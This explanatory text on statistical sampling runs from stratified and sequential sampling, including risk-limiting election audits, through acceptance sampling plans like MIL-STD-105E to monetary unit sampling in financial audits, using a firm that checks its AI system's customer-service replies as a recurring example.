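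Suppose 200 of the firm's 10,000 daily replies are in Portuguese, and 10% of those are wrong. A plain sample of 200 will contain about four Portuguese replies, and on two days out of three it will contain no Portuguese errors. In a stratified sample, the firm divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. If it checks 50 Portuguese replies and 150 of the other 9,800, it has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one Portuguese error. However, the estimate of the error rate across all 10,000 replies becomes slightly less precise, with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.0.

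The firm must weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the population. Suppose reviewers find five errors in the 50 Portuguese replies (10%) and three in the other 150 (2%). Adding them up gives eight errors in 200, or 4%, which is too high because the firm deliberately checked a lot of Portuguese. Portuguese replies are only 2% of the population, so the correct estimate is 2% of 10% plus 98% of 2%, or about 2.2%. Georgia's officials made a similar mistake when they said that the runoff's discrepancy rate would produce roughly 3,500 discrepancies in an election with five million ballots. That figure fits only if voters mark all five million by hand. At the runoff's overall rate, there would be about 100.

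The firm can form strata from anything it knows about every reply before checking, such as the reply's language, subject or the AI model's confidence in it.

Reviewers may also target replies that are likely to be wrong, such as those customers complained about. If they read 100 of these and find 30 wrong, they can correct far more errors than they would find in a random sample of 100. But the targeted sample cannot show how common errors are across all replies. If the firm combines it with the day's random sample of 200, which contains 4 errors, it gets 34 errors in 300, or 11%, when the true rate is 2%. The firm should report the two results separately.

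The firm can combine both results in one estimate if it treats the complaints as a stratum, checks every one, and draws 200 replies at random from the other 9,900. If three of those 200 are wrong, about 150 of the 9,900 probably are. Adding the 30 known errors gives about 180, or 1.8%. But if reviewers pick only the complaints that look most serious, they cannot draw any conclusion about the ones they left out. Election auditors can add targeted batches on the same principle, and *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a rigorous way to do so, which can also make an audit more efficient.

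### Stopping early

The intervals so far assume that the firm chose its sample size in advance. Suppose its error rate is exactly 3%, and a manager wants to show that it is lower. He needs 99 clean replies, which he will get by luck about one time in 20. If he draws a fresh 99 whenever a sample contains an error, up to ten samples in all, his chance of a clean one rises to about 40%. A colleague who sees only the clean sample will trust it too much.

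Looking repeatedly at one growing sample causes a similar problem. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson, a medical statistician, explained it to doctors. If researchers test a useless drug once, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it works. If they test the accumulating results ten times and stop as soon as the drug appears to work, the chance is nearly 20%. McPherson showed that planning the ten tests in advance and using a stricter significance threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall chance back to 5%.

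Many companies face the same temptation when they run A/B tests, which show two versions of a web page to random visitors. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, reported that constant checking can more than double the false alarm rate in a test with 10,000 observations, and a company that keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm. Johari and colleagues thought companies were right to want quick results and changed the statistics to allow early stopping. One tool that does this is the confidence sequence, which *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) compares with an ordinary interval. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The user can stop at any point and trust the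 latest interval, but it will be wider than an ordinary one from the same data.

Election audits use the same idea to avoid counting every ballot. Philip Stark first set out the risk-limiting audit in 2008, according to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026). Auditors draw random paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop too soon when the reported winner lost. With a 10% risk limit, an audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong result. People sometimes misread the 10% as the chance that the final result is wrong.

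Lindeman and Stark give a version that needs only a pocket calculator, based on a test by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose a candidate reportedly won 60% of the votes. The auditors subtract a point for error, leaving 59%, and start with a score of 1. They multiply the score by 1.18 (twice 0.59) each time they draw a ballot for the winner, and by 0.82 (twice 0.41) each time they draw one for anyone else. They stop and confirm the result if the score passes 9.9, and count every ballot if it drops below 0.011. Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough to confirm the result, since 1.18 to the 14th power is about 10.15.

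The auditors can look at the score after every ballot because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the race was a tie, the next ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.18 or by 0.82, so on average the score doesn't change. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has only about a one in ten chance of ever reaching $9.90, however long he plays. If the reported winner lost, the score is even less likely to get that high.

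The number of ballots auditors need to draw depends mostly on how close the race was. If the winner received 60% of the vote, they should expect to draw about 120 ballots, compared with about 480 at 55% and about 3,860 at 52%. The number of voters hardly matters. In California in 2008, where Barack Obama won 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots, an audit would have needed roughly 97. Under a law that fixes the share of ballots to count, as Wyoming's does, auditors do the same amount of work after a landslide as after a narrow win.

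Auditors need far fewer ballots if they can compare each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of how it read that ballot. With a margin of four points, they can stop after about 120 ballots if all of them match. In Merced County, California, in 2011, auditors confirmed two local contests by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched. In November 2026, Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit of a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). With a margin that wide, auditors comparing single ballots could stop after about 40 if they all matched.

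All of this depends on the paper ballots being intact. If someone has lost, added or altered ballots, even a full hand count may confirm the wrong winner. *Auditing Elections*, a set of course notes, therefore has officials check seals, storage and ballot numbers first.

The firm can adapt Wald's method to show that its error rate is below 3%. Its reviewers start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.01 (0.98 divided by 0.97) for each correct reply and by 0.67 (0.02 divided by 0.03) for each wrong one, and stop when it reaches 20. If the true rate is 3% or more, the score has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the manager checks it. If the true rate is 2%, reaching 20 takes about 1,500 replies on average, or nearly eight days of samples, and the rate has to hold steady over that time. If the score never reaches 20, the firm can read every reply, as election officials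 would count every ballot, but the replies will already have been sent.

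## Accepting or rejecting a batch from a sample

To stop wrong replies from reaching customers, the firm has to hold replies before sending them. Suppose it holds each day's 10,000 replies as one batch until reviewers have checked a random sample of 200. If five or fewer are wrong, the reviewers correct those and the firm sends the batch. Otherwise, the firm rejects the batch, and people read all of it before anything goes out.

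Statisticians call this a single sampling plan. It has two numbers, the sample size n (here 200) and the acceptance number c (here 5), which is the most errors the sample may contain. The reviewers can stop and reject the batch as soon as they find a sixth error.

Dodge and Romig advised factories to form each batch from items made under the same conditions. If the AI supplier updates its model at noon, the firm should split the day's work into two batches. Otherwise, it could accept bad work from the afternoon because the morning's work was good. Each batch would need its own sample of about 200 to give the same protection.

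### The operating characteristic curve

An operating characteristic curve shows how likely a plan is to lead to acceptance at each possible error rate. If a share p of replies is wrong, a sample of n contains m = np errors on average. When errors are rare and the sample is a small part of the batch, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives a good approximation to the chance of finding c or fewer:

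P = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^c/c!)

At a 2% error rate, m is 4 and the chance of five or fewer errors is 79%. The firm's curve runs through these points:

| Error rate in the batch | Average errors in the sample | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 2 | 98% |
| 2% | 4 | 79% |
| 3% | 6 | 45% |
| 4% | 8 | 19% |
| 5% | 10 | 7% |

Full review without mistakes would accept every batch with a defect rate below the standard and reject every batch above it. Larger samples come closer to this by making the curve of acceptance probability against defect rate steeper, but they require more inspection. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* takes a batch of 500 in which 5% defective is acceptable. An inspector checks 51 items to have only about a 20% chance of accepting a batch that is 15% defective, and 226 items, nearly half the batch, to have the same chance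 of accepting one that is 8% defective.

Buyers and sellers usually agree on two points on the curve. The acceptance quality limit (AQL) is the worst average error rate that the buyer will tolerate over a series of batches, and the producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a batch with exactly that error rate. The lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD) is an error rate that the buyer wants to be nearly sure of rejecting in any single batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a batch that bad. By convention, the producer's risk is about 5% and the consumer's risk is 10%. If the firm sets its AQL at 1%, its producer's risk is a little under 2%. Its LTPD at a 10% consumer's risk is about 4.6%, so a batch with 460 wrong replies would go out about one time in ten.

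Dodge and Romig measured the producer's risk at the factory's usual error rate. The firm's usual rate is 2%, so its risk by that definition is 21%.

### Looking up a plan

The firm can look up this plan in a published table. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E, is the last version of the military standard. The user chooses an AQL and an inspection level, which sets how sample size grows with batch size. The batch size and inspection level determine a code letter, and the letter and AQL determine the plan. For a batch of 3,201 to 10,000 items at the usual level, the letter is L and the sample is 200. With an AQL of 1%, the inspector accepts the batch on five errors and rejects it on six. For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 and an AQL of 1.5%, *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a sample of 125, again with five errors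 allowed. Both samples contain about two errors on average when the error rate is at the AQL.

Under the firm's plan, a batch with 2% wrong goes out four times in five, and one with 3% wrong almost half the time, though a manager who sees "AQL 1%" on a contract may think that no more than 1% of any batch is wrong. The Department of Defense warned in 1989 that the AQL relates to a series of batches and does not alone give the chance of accepting an individual batch. ASTM (2008), a standards organisation, replaced the military definition with "the worst tolerable process average". The US government publishes operating characteristic curves along with the plans in *7 CFR Part 43* of the Code of Federal Regulations, so a buyer can see the risk for each error rate.

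The limit also does not give a supplier permission to knowingly deliver errors, as the Department of Defense's 1963 edition made clear. That edition allowed the buyer to require a supplier to inspect every unit for critical defects, which could injure someone or disable a major piece of equipment. The firm follows the same principle when it reads every reply about product safety.

A buyer who cares about each batch should start from the LTPD. Dodge and Romig gave an example with batches of 1,000, an LTPD of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%. Many plans meet those terms, and the best is the one that requires the least total inspection, given that the factory normally produces 0.45% defective items and fully inspects every rejected batch.

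| Sample size | Defects allowed | Normal batches rejected | Items checked per batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 28.7% | 340 |
| 125 | 1 | 10.9% | 220 |
| 170 | 2 | 4.2% | 205 |
| 250 | 4 | 0.6% | 255 |
| 325 | 6 | under 0.1% | 325 |

The smallest sample requires the most work, because it leads inspectors to reject more than a quarter of perfectly ordinary batches.

Managers often prefer to allow no errors in the sample. The textbook extract *Statistical Quality Control* attributes this to the mistaken belief that a perfect sample means a perfect batch. If the firm allowed no errors in its sample of 200 replies, it would reject 87% of batches with a 1% error rate, but it would still accept 37% of batches with a 0.5% error rate, or 50 wrong replies. The book also describes a common older rule, which is to sample 10% of each batch and allow no defects. Under this rule, a batch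 that is 4% defective passes 81% of the time if it has 50 items but less than 2% of the time if it has 1,000, so a poor supplier could get more batches accepted by making them small.

A double sampling plan usually reduces the number of items inspectors check. In an example from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, inspectors using a single sample check 134 items from a batch of 1,000 and accept the batch if they find three or fewer defective. Under the double plan, they check 88, accept on one or none, and reject on four or more. If they find two or three, they check another 88 and accept if the two samples together contain four or fewer. Both plans give about an 8% chance of accepting a batch that is 5% defective, but when 1% are defective the double plan needs only about 106 checks on average. Dodge and Romig noticed that people liked the idea of a second chance, though the extra handling often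 cost more than the saved checks.

### Full review of rejected batches

The firm's full review of rejected batches is rectification, also called rectifying inspection. The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the error rate that remains after this. If reviewers never miss an error, a rejected batch goes out with none. In an accepted batch they correct only the errors in the sample, and the other N − n items contain p(N − n) errors on average. The firm accepts a share P of its batches, so the average number of errors per batch is P × p(N − n). Dividing by the batch size gives

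AOQ = p × P × (N − n)/N

For the firm this is 0.02 × 0.785 × 0.98, or 1.54%. The average number of replies checked per day is n + (1 − P)(N − n).

| Error rate before checking | Error rate after checking | Replies checked per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 360 |
| 2% | 1.54% | 2,300 |
| 3% | 1.31% | 5,600 |
| 4% | 0.75% | 8,100 |
| 5% | 0.33% | 9,300 |

When the system is very bad, reviewers read nearly everything, so customers receive fewer errors than when it is mediocre. The share of wrong replies reaching customers peaks at about 1.55%, when the system gets 2.2% of replies wrong. Dodge and Romig called this peak the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL) and published tables that let a factory choose the limit it wanted. They recommended these tables for a steady flow of items that get mixed together in a storeroom, and the LTPD tables for buyers who receive separate shipments.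 The limit is a long-run average, so a single accepted batch can have a much higher error rate.

The workload is also uneven. Reviewers work ten hours a day in total on four days out of five, but the fifth requires 500 hours. A firm that cannot find the sixty people needed at short notice will be tempted to send the rejected batch anyway.

The limit also holds only if reviewers never miss an error, as Dodge and Romig assumed. Suppose reviewers catch only 70% of errors, both in the sample and in full review, and the true rate is 5%. They find about seven errors in a typical sample instead of ten, so the firm accepts 30% of batches instead of 7%. After full review, the rejected batches still go out with almost a third of their errors. Overall, about 2.5% of the replies customers receive are wrong, well above the supposed maximum of 1.55%. At a true rate of 10%, about 3% would be wrong.

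Dodge and Romig thought the main benefit came from the cost of rejections. When quality slips, the inspection bill rises, which gives managers a reason "in a language well understood by all" to find the cause. As a result, in their experience, the long-run outgoing error rate rarely exceeded half the limit. This works best if the people who can fix the problem also bear the cost. Western Electric's *Inspection Procedures* says that when a factory sorts products to improve quality, the production department should do the sorting while inspectors only take samples. The team that runs the firm's AI system should therefore supply the sixty readers.

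### Changing how much to check

A supplier with a long record of good batches needs less checking than one whose last two were bad. Under the 1989 military standard, inspectors begin with normal inspection. They switch to tightened inspection if they reject two batches within five in a row, and return to normal after accepting five in a row. If they have accepted ten in a row with few total errors and production is steady, they may use reduced inspection, which has a smaller sample. They go back to normal as soon as they reject a batch or production becomes irregular. If they reject five batches during one spell of tightened inspection, they must stop sampling until someone corrects the cause.

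For the firm, tightened inspection means checking the same 200 replies but accepting the batch only if no more than three are wrong, and reduced inspection means checking 80. If 1% of its replies are wrong, the firm will accept about 98% of batches with or without the tightening rules. At 2%, it will switch to tightened inspection after about 12 days on average, and will then accept only 43% of batches. It has a 93% chance of reaching its fifth rejection before it can return to normal inspection, typically after about nine days of tightened inspection. The firm will therefore probably have to stop sampling within roughly three weeks and read every reply until the system improves.

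*Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) gives similar results for many plans under the 1963 version, in which inspectors stopped after ten consecutive batches on tightened inspection. When the error rate was twice the AQL, inspectors typically had to stop after 20 to 35 batches.

Rules for switching between normal and tightened inspection give a small sample some of the power of a large one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example with batches of 151 to 280 items and an AQL of 1%. The inspector checks 50 items under normal inspection and 80 under tightened, and accepts the batch if at most one is defective. A single plan with the same overall chance of accepting a batch at each defect rate would need a sample of 233. But the chapter also finds that the inspector accepts 95% of batches only if the defect rate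 is as low as about 0.5%, half the AQL in the contract.

Suppliers therefore had reason to complain. For plans that allow no errors, Brown and Rutemiller's tables show that a supplier exactly at the AQL had about 13% of its batches rejected, and that the buyer had to stop sampling after only about 100 batches. In another paper, they report that Japanese manufacturers in particular criticised the rules as too severe on acceptable products, and they examine a gentler version from the Japanese Standards Association.

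These rules need batches, and a production line may not have natural ones. Dodge's 1943 plan works item by item instead. Its aim, according to Mikami's *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1956), is to hold the share of defective items in the accepted product to a chosen low figure. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a random fraction f. After finding a defective item, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

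If q = 1 − p is the chance that an item is right, the average share of items checked is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)q^i)

Suppose a firm's reviewers check every reply until they find 50 right ones in a row (i = 50), then sample one in ten (f = 1/10) until they find an error, and then return to checking every reply. If 2% of replies are wrong (p = 0.02, q = 0.98), the first stage takes an average of (1 − q^i)/(pq^i), or about 87, checks. The second stage covers an average of 1/(fp), or 500, replies, of which reviewers check 50. They therefore check about 137 of every 587 replies, a fraction F of about 23%. The error rate that reaches customers is p(1 − F), about 1.5%. If the system's error rate jumps to 10%, reviewers soon check about 96% of replies.

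Under this plan, no reply has to wait for the rest of a day's batch, and the firm can immediately send any reply that reviewers do not select. However, the number of reviewers needed can change within minutes.

Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as each item having the same chance of being defective, independent of the others. Under that assumption, the firm's settings keep the average rate of wrong replies sent to at most about 2.2%. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without the assumption, but it is higher. If a system wrote only correct replies while people checked everything, and only wrong ones while they sampled, an average of nine wrong replies would go out before a reviewer picked one. Fifty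 correct replies would follow, and 15% of the replies sent would be wrong. No ordinary fault would match the reviewers' switches between checking and sampling so closely, but faults that come in bursts can also push the rate above 2.2%.

Skip-lot plans apply the same idea to whole batches. For example, an inspector who has accepted ten batches in a row might inspect only one batch in four, chosen at random, and go back to inspecting every batch after a rejection. The formula for F still works if q is the chance of accepting a batch. Under its plan of sampling 200 replies and allowing up to five errors, the firm would inspect about 28% of its batches if the error rate were 1%, and about 79% if it were 2%. Skipping makes sense when each inspection has a high fixed cost, such as sending someone to a distant factory. The firm has no such cost, and checking 50 replies every day would catch a faulty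 model update sooner than checking 200 every fourth day.

### What the sample says about the rest of its batch

At an error rate of 2%, the firm's batch plan and its continuous plan have almost the same effect. Under each, reviewers read about 2,300 replies a day, and about 1.5% of outgoing replies are wrong. This follows from a result the statistician Alexander Mood published in 1943.

Suppose each reply has the same chance p of being wrong, whatever happens to the others. The chance of finding r errors in the sample and s in the rest of the batch is then simply the product of the two separate chances:

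P(r, s) = [C(n, r) p^r q^(n−r)] × [C(N−n, s) p^s q^(N−n−s)]

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Nothing in the second bracket depends on r. If the sample has no errors, the other 9,800 replies contain 196 on average, and if it has ten, they still contain 196 on average. The number of errors in the sample can help the firm estimate p, but if it already knows p, the sample tells it nothing more about that day's batch.

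Under these conditions, rejecting a batch amounts to choosing a day at random for full review. Each reply has a 2% chance of being wrong, so reviewers who check 2,300 replies will correct about 46 errors, however the firm chooses those replies.

*Statistical Quality Control* shows the same thing in a factory where 4% of the items are defective and ship in batches of 50. An inspector checks five items from each batch and accepts the batch if all five are good. He rejects 18.5% of the batches, and 3.6% of the items in the accepted ones are defective. This small improvement comes only from the five items he found to be good. Once he has removed the defective items he found, the rest of a rejected batch is hardly worse than an accepted one.

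In one of Brown and Rutemiller's cost examples, the process is always 4% defective, and a defective item costs $10 to replace if an inspector finds it and $30 if someone finds it later. Sampling with full review of rejected batches costs $1.36 per item, compared with $1.60 for checking everything. Releasing every item unchecked, as Deming's all-or-none rule would suggest, would cost only 4% of $30, or $1.20 per item.

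Brown and Rutemiller recognise that accepted and rejected batches have the same underlying quality in this case. They say the purpose of sampling is to guard against sudden increases in the error rate. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, similarly says that the limits the classical plans impose protect against outliers.

The firm can gain a lot from batch decisions if its error rate varies from day to day. Suppose that 1% of replies are wrong on nine days out of ten, but 11% are wrong on the tenth, after a faulty update. The average is still 2%. Under the plan, the firm will accept 98% of the good batches and almost none of the bad ones. Reviewers will read about 1,300 replies a day on average, and 0.87% of outgoing replies will be wrong. With a steady error rate of 2%, they would read 2,300 a day and leave 1.54% wrong. An AI system's errors probably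 vary like this, since one out-of-date price list can cause the same mistake in hundreds of replies on the same day.

Sampling can even mislead if batches vary less than they would by chance. If a supplier mixes its products so that every batch of 10,000 contains exactly 200 defective items, a batch whose sample contains ten of them has 190 left, while a batch with a clean sample still has all 200. A buyer who rejects the first batch and accepts the second therefore accepts the one with more defective items among its unsampled products.

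Batch decisions also make sense for a buyer who knows nothing about the supplier's process, or who receives a single shipment. The buyer can't rely on a long-run error rate, so the sample may be the best evidence available.

### Deming's objection to mass inspection

The third of Deming's fourteen points for managers, from the 1980s, was to stop depending on mass inspection to achieve quality and to build quality into the product in the first place. Inspection comes too late, because by then the item is already good or bad and the factory has paid to make it. A sampling plan that accepts a batch with up to five defective items in the sample also lets managers treat some errors as normal.

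His earlier point that verdicts depend on the inspector also applies here. A strict reviewer who counts one borderline reply as an error can raise the total from five errors to six and send 9,800 more replies to full review.

Supporters of sampling had already accepted part of this argument. Dodge and Romig wrote in 1941 that getting at causes was the most efficient way to control quality, and recommended plotting sample results over time to help find them. In a 1942 passage that NIST quotes, Dodge said his system was meant to protect the consumer while encouraging the producer to control the process. He and Deming both wanted better processes, but Dodge thought rejected batches would push producers to improve.

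*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a practical reply to Deming. In the early 1980s, Ford bought so many parts that it could demand that its suppliers prove their processes were under statistical control. A small manufacturer can't do that, but it can return bad batches, which costs the supplier money. Similarly, the firm probably can't tell its AI supplier how to train a model, but it can refuse an update that fails a sample. Deming's advice applies directly to the parts of the process that the firm controls, including the instructions and records it gives the system. If half the wrong replies come from one outdated returns policy, correcting the policy will reduce errors more than any sampling plan would.

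The Department of Defense moved towards Deming's position. The 1989 edition of its standard says that military specifications should not require particular sampling plans or AQLs. In 1996, a year after cancelling that standard, the department issued MIL-STD-1916, which includes guidance on managing quality and on control charts. It still contains sampling plans, but none allows any errors in the sample.

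## Sampling by value in financial audits

A count of wrong replies gives a refund that is $5 too high the same weight as one that is $5,000 too high. An auditor needs to measure error in money, because he has to find out whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, an error big enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. If the ledger shows that customers owe the company £31.5m, a few thousand pounds of mistakes will hardly matter, but a few million will. For each balance, he sets a tolerable misstatement, the largest total error he can accept. He usually sets it at performance materiality, which is below the amount that would matter for the accounts as a whole, to leave room for errors he doesn't find.

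Auditors also sample a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. They count how often the control failed, so the result is a rate instead of an amount of money.

Under the international auditing standards, auditors can test every item in a population, pick specific items or take a sample. A balance of six property loans, for example, is small enough to test in full. If auditors pick specific items, such as the largest invoices or those entered late at night, they can draw no firm conclusion about the rest. If they take a sample, every item must have a chance of selection, and they draw a conclusion about the whole population. They often combine methods by testing the riskiest items individually and sampling the others. *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023), by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found that seven big audit firms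 all allowed this.

### Monetary unit sampling

In monetary unit sampling, the auditor treats each pound in the ledger as a separate item. He picks pounds at random and checks the invoices they belong to. An invoice for £200,000 contains 200 times as many pounds as one for £1,000, so he is 200 times as likely to pick it. The number of pounds to pick is

n = (value of the population × confidence factor) / tolerable misstatement

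At 95% confidence the factor is 3.0, as in the rule for samples with no errors. The FRC ran one case through all seven firms' sample-size calculators. The population was worth £31.5m, performance materiality was £1.2m, risk was at the highest level, and the auditor had no evidence from controls or other tests. The formula gives 3.0 × 31.5/1.2, or a sample of 79 pounds after rounding up. The calculators gave 71 to 79 items. If the calculator that gave 71 used the same formula, its confidence level was about 93%.

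To select the invoices, the auditor divides £1.2m by 3.0 to get a sampling interval of £400,000. He picks a random starting point within the first £400,000, say the 150,000th pound, and then takes every 400,000th pound after it. Suppose the ledger begins like this:

| Invoice | Amount | Running total | Pound picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £90,000 | £90,000 | none |
| B | £230,000 | £320,000 | 150,000th |
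| C | £60,000 | £380,000 | none |
| D | £520,000 | £900,000 | 550,000th |
| E | £40,000 | £940,000 | none |
| F | £25,000 | £965,000 | 950,000th |
| G | £300,000 | £1,265,000 | none |

For invoices up to £400,000, the chance of selection is the amount divided by the interval. F was selected despite its 6% chance, while G, with a 75% chance, was not. The method's main strength is that it always selects an invoice larger than the interval, such as D. If one of 10,000 invoices is a £1.2m fake, a plain random sample of 79 has less than a 1% chance of including it, but monetary unit sampling always includes it. An invoice that large also contains three of the picked pounds, so the auditor may check fewer than 79 invoices.

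He then compares each invoice with other evidence, for instance by asking the customer what it owes. Suppose invoice F is recorded at £25,000 but the customer owes only £20,000. The error is £5,000, or 20% of the recorded amount. Because F represents £400,000 of the ledger, the auditor projects an error of 20% of that, or £80,000. If D is wrong by £5,000, he counts only £5,000, because every invoice that large is in the sample.

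He also needs an upper bound on the misstatement. With no errors in the sample, it would be 3.0 × £400,000, or £1.2m, which equals the tolerable misstatement. At 95% confidence, one error raises the factor from 3.0 to about 4.75, so the auditor adds the difference, 1.75, times the projected £80,000. The bound becomes £1.34m, and he can no longer conclude that the balance is acceptable, although his best estimate of the error is only £80,000. He can check more invoices, or find out why F was wrong and ask the company to look for similar mistakes. Statisticians call this upper bound the Stringer bound, after Kenneth Stringer, whose sampling plan Haskins & Sells adopted in 1962.

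Auditors can easily overlook how much a small error matters. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed the sampling experts at the national offices of six large international firms, including the Big Four. One expert said that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small. Another said that most auditors couldn't recalculate the projection by hand. All six firms generally required projection, but they differed on when a team could treat an error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection. One firm banned this practice, while teams at another used it in somewhat less than half of the cases in which they sampled.

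Auditors who sample items instead of pounds commonly project errors in one of two ways. The difference method multiplies the average error per item by the number of items. The ratio method applies the sample's percentage error to the whole balance. *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, a former standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audits of American public companies, gives an example in which an auditor checks every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds $3,000 of overstatement. By the difference method, he projects $60,000. Suppose the 1,000 items add up to $1m, but the 50 he checked happen to be large and add up to $100,000. By the ratio method, he would project 3% of $1m, or $30,000. If the tolerable misstatement were $50,000, he might accept the balance by the ratio method and reject it by the difference method. One of the six firms in the survey calculated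 both projections and used the larger.

### Understated and missing items

The method works well when recorded amounts are too high, because an inflated invoice contains more pounds and is more likely to be selected, but it works badly when they are too low. An invoice that should be £400,000 but appears in the ledger as £1,000 has a one in 400 chance of selection. The upper bound also assumes that no invoice is wrong by more than its recorded amount, but this error is 399 times the recorded amount.

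A missing invoice has no chance of being selected. Under AU Section 350, an auditor who suspected missing items had to sample from a source that would include them. He could look for unrecorded purchases by taking payments the company made after year-end and checking whether it had recorded the debts in time, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents.

The customer-service firm would have the same difficulty. Suppose its AI system promises $300,000 in refunds in a month, and managers would tolerate $15,000 of wrong promises. The formula gives a sample of 60 refunds, one for every $5,000 promised, so reviewers will check every refund of $5,000 or more. But if the system wrongly refuses a refund, the recorded amount is zero, and reviewers will never pick that refusal. To find those errors, the firm has to sample the refusals separately.

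Auditors also test the list they sample from, usually with a small fixed number of items. They might take 15 supplier invoices and check that each appears in the company's list of unpaid bills. The FRC found that teams often confused this check with the test of the amounts. An auditor who needs 40 items to judge the balance and 15 to judge the list should select 40, test the amounts on all of them and use 15 of them to check the list. Some teams selected only the smaller number and tested only those amounts.

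### Confidence levels and credit for other evidence

The standards do not prescribe a confidence level or a sample size, so each firm sets its own. Most of the seven British firms started from the AICPA's sampling guide. FRC staff compared the firms' methods, guidance and software from December 2021 onwards, questioned the firms, read working papers from eight audits under inspection and reviewed earlier inspection findings. The staff did not have the full audit files and did not assess the quality of the audits. Their evidence is therefore much stronger on the firms' rules than on how often auditors break them.

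The firms asked for more confidence where a balance was more likely to be wrong, leaving aside the company's controls. A balance based on complicated estimates, for example, carries more risk than a bank balance. The last column of this table shows how many items the formula gives for each level in the £31.5m population.

| Risk | Confidence required | Items, with no other evidence |
|---|---|---|
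| Significant | 90–95% | 61–79 |
| High | 80–90% | 43–61 |
| Medium | 70% | 32 |
| Low | 33–50% | 11–19 |

A 95% confidence level means that if £1.2m of the balance is wrong, a sample of 79 pounds has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong pound. The FRC defines it as a 95% probability that the balance is not materially misstated, which is a common misreading. That probability also depends on how likely the balance was to be materially misstated before the auditor started.

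An auditor can get some of the confidence he needs from work other than the sample, such as testing the company's controls. He can also run a substantive analytical procedure, in which he predicts a figure and compares it with the accounts. For example, he might predict a landlord's rental income by multiplying the number of flats by the average rent. Among the seven firms, such a procedure could supply 40% to 60% confidence, and data analytics 20% to 60%. The auditor picks the amount from a drop-down menu in the calculator, which then gives a smaller sample size.

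In the FRC's illustration, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from work on controls and the remaining 30% from a sample. By the formula, 30% requires only 10 items from the £31.5m population. But confidence levels can't be added this way. If the work on controls would miss a material error 40% of the time and the sample would miss it 70% of the time, and the two are independent, both will miss it 28% of the time. That leaves 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would have to supply 75%, which takes 37 items. A firm whose calculator added the percentages would therefore approve samples that are much too small. The FRC notes that such percentages are hard to assign to work that isn't statistical.

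Several teams had also relied on their other audit work more than it justified, which left their samples too small to support a conclusion. If an auditor checks 37 items because he is relying on controls, but his tests of those controls provided no evidence, his chance of missing a £1.2m error is about 24%, not the 10% he planned for. Teams usually did not record why they thought they had the other evidence. In two cases, however, teams selected more items than they needed, and some auditors were reluctant to reduce a sample even when they had good evidence from elsewhere.

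Christensen and colleagues found a similar range of confidence levels in their survey, from 30% to 96%. Two of the firms often assumed an expected error of zero, while another assumed 20% of the tolerable misstatement. A common version of the formula subtracts 1.6 times the expected error from the tolerable misstatement before dividing by the result. In the FRC's case, that 20% expected error would raise the sample from 79 items to 116.

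This helps explain why the British calculators gave such similar results while the firms in the survey seemed to differ so much. The FRC fixed the risk, the materiality and the other evidence, which left little room for the results to differ. In a real audit, people choose those inputs, and in experiments some auditors have adjusted them to get a smaller sample. Neither source shows how often that happens in practice, since the survey covered only the firms' policies and the FRC looked at few files.

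### Testing controls

Auditors at the seven firms checked between 10 and 60 cases to test a control that operates many times a day, such as the approval of payments, and usually planned for no failures. If the sample contains no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 90% confidence is 3.8% for 60 cases and 21% for 10. The FRC says firms seldom use either extreme. They use 10 when the risk is low and the auditor relies little on the control, and 60 in situations such as relying on a single control. The FRC also judged that the firms tolerated broadly similar failure rates.

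The American survey gives a narrower range of 22 to 59 cases. An auditor needs 22 cases to rule out a 10% failure rate with 90% confidence, and 59 to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence. These rates can be higher than the 1% or 2% error rates that worry the customer-service firm because a failed control does not necessarily cause an error in the accounts. For example, a clerk may have paid the right supplier the right amount without getting a signature.

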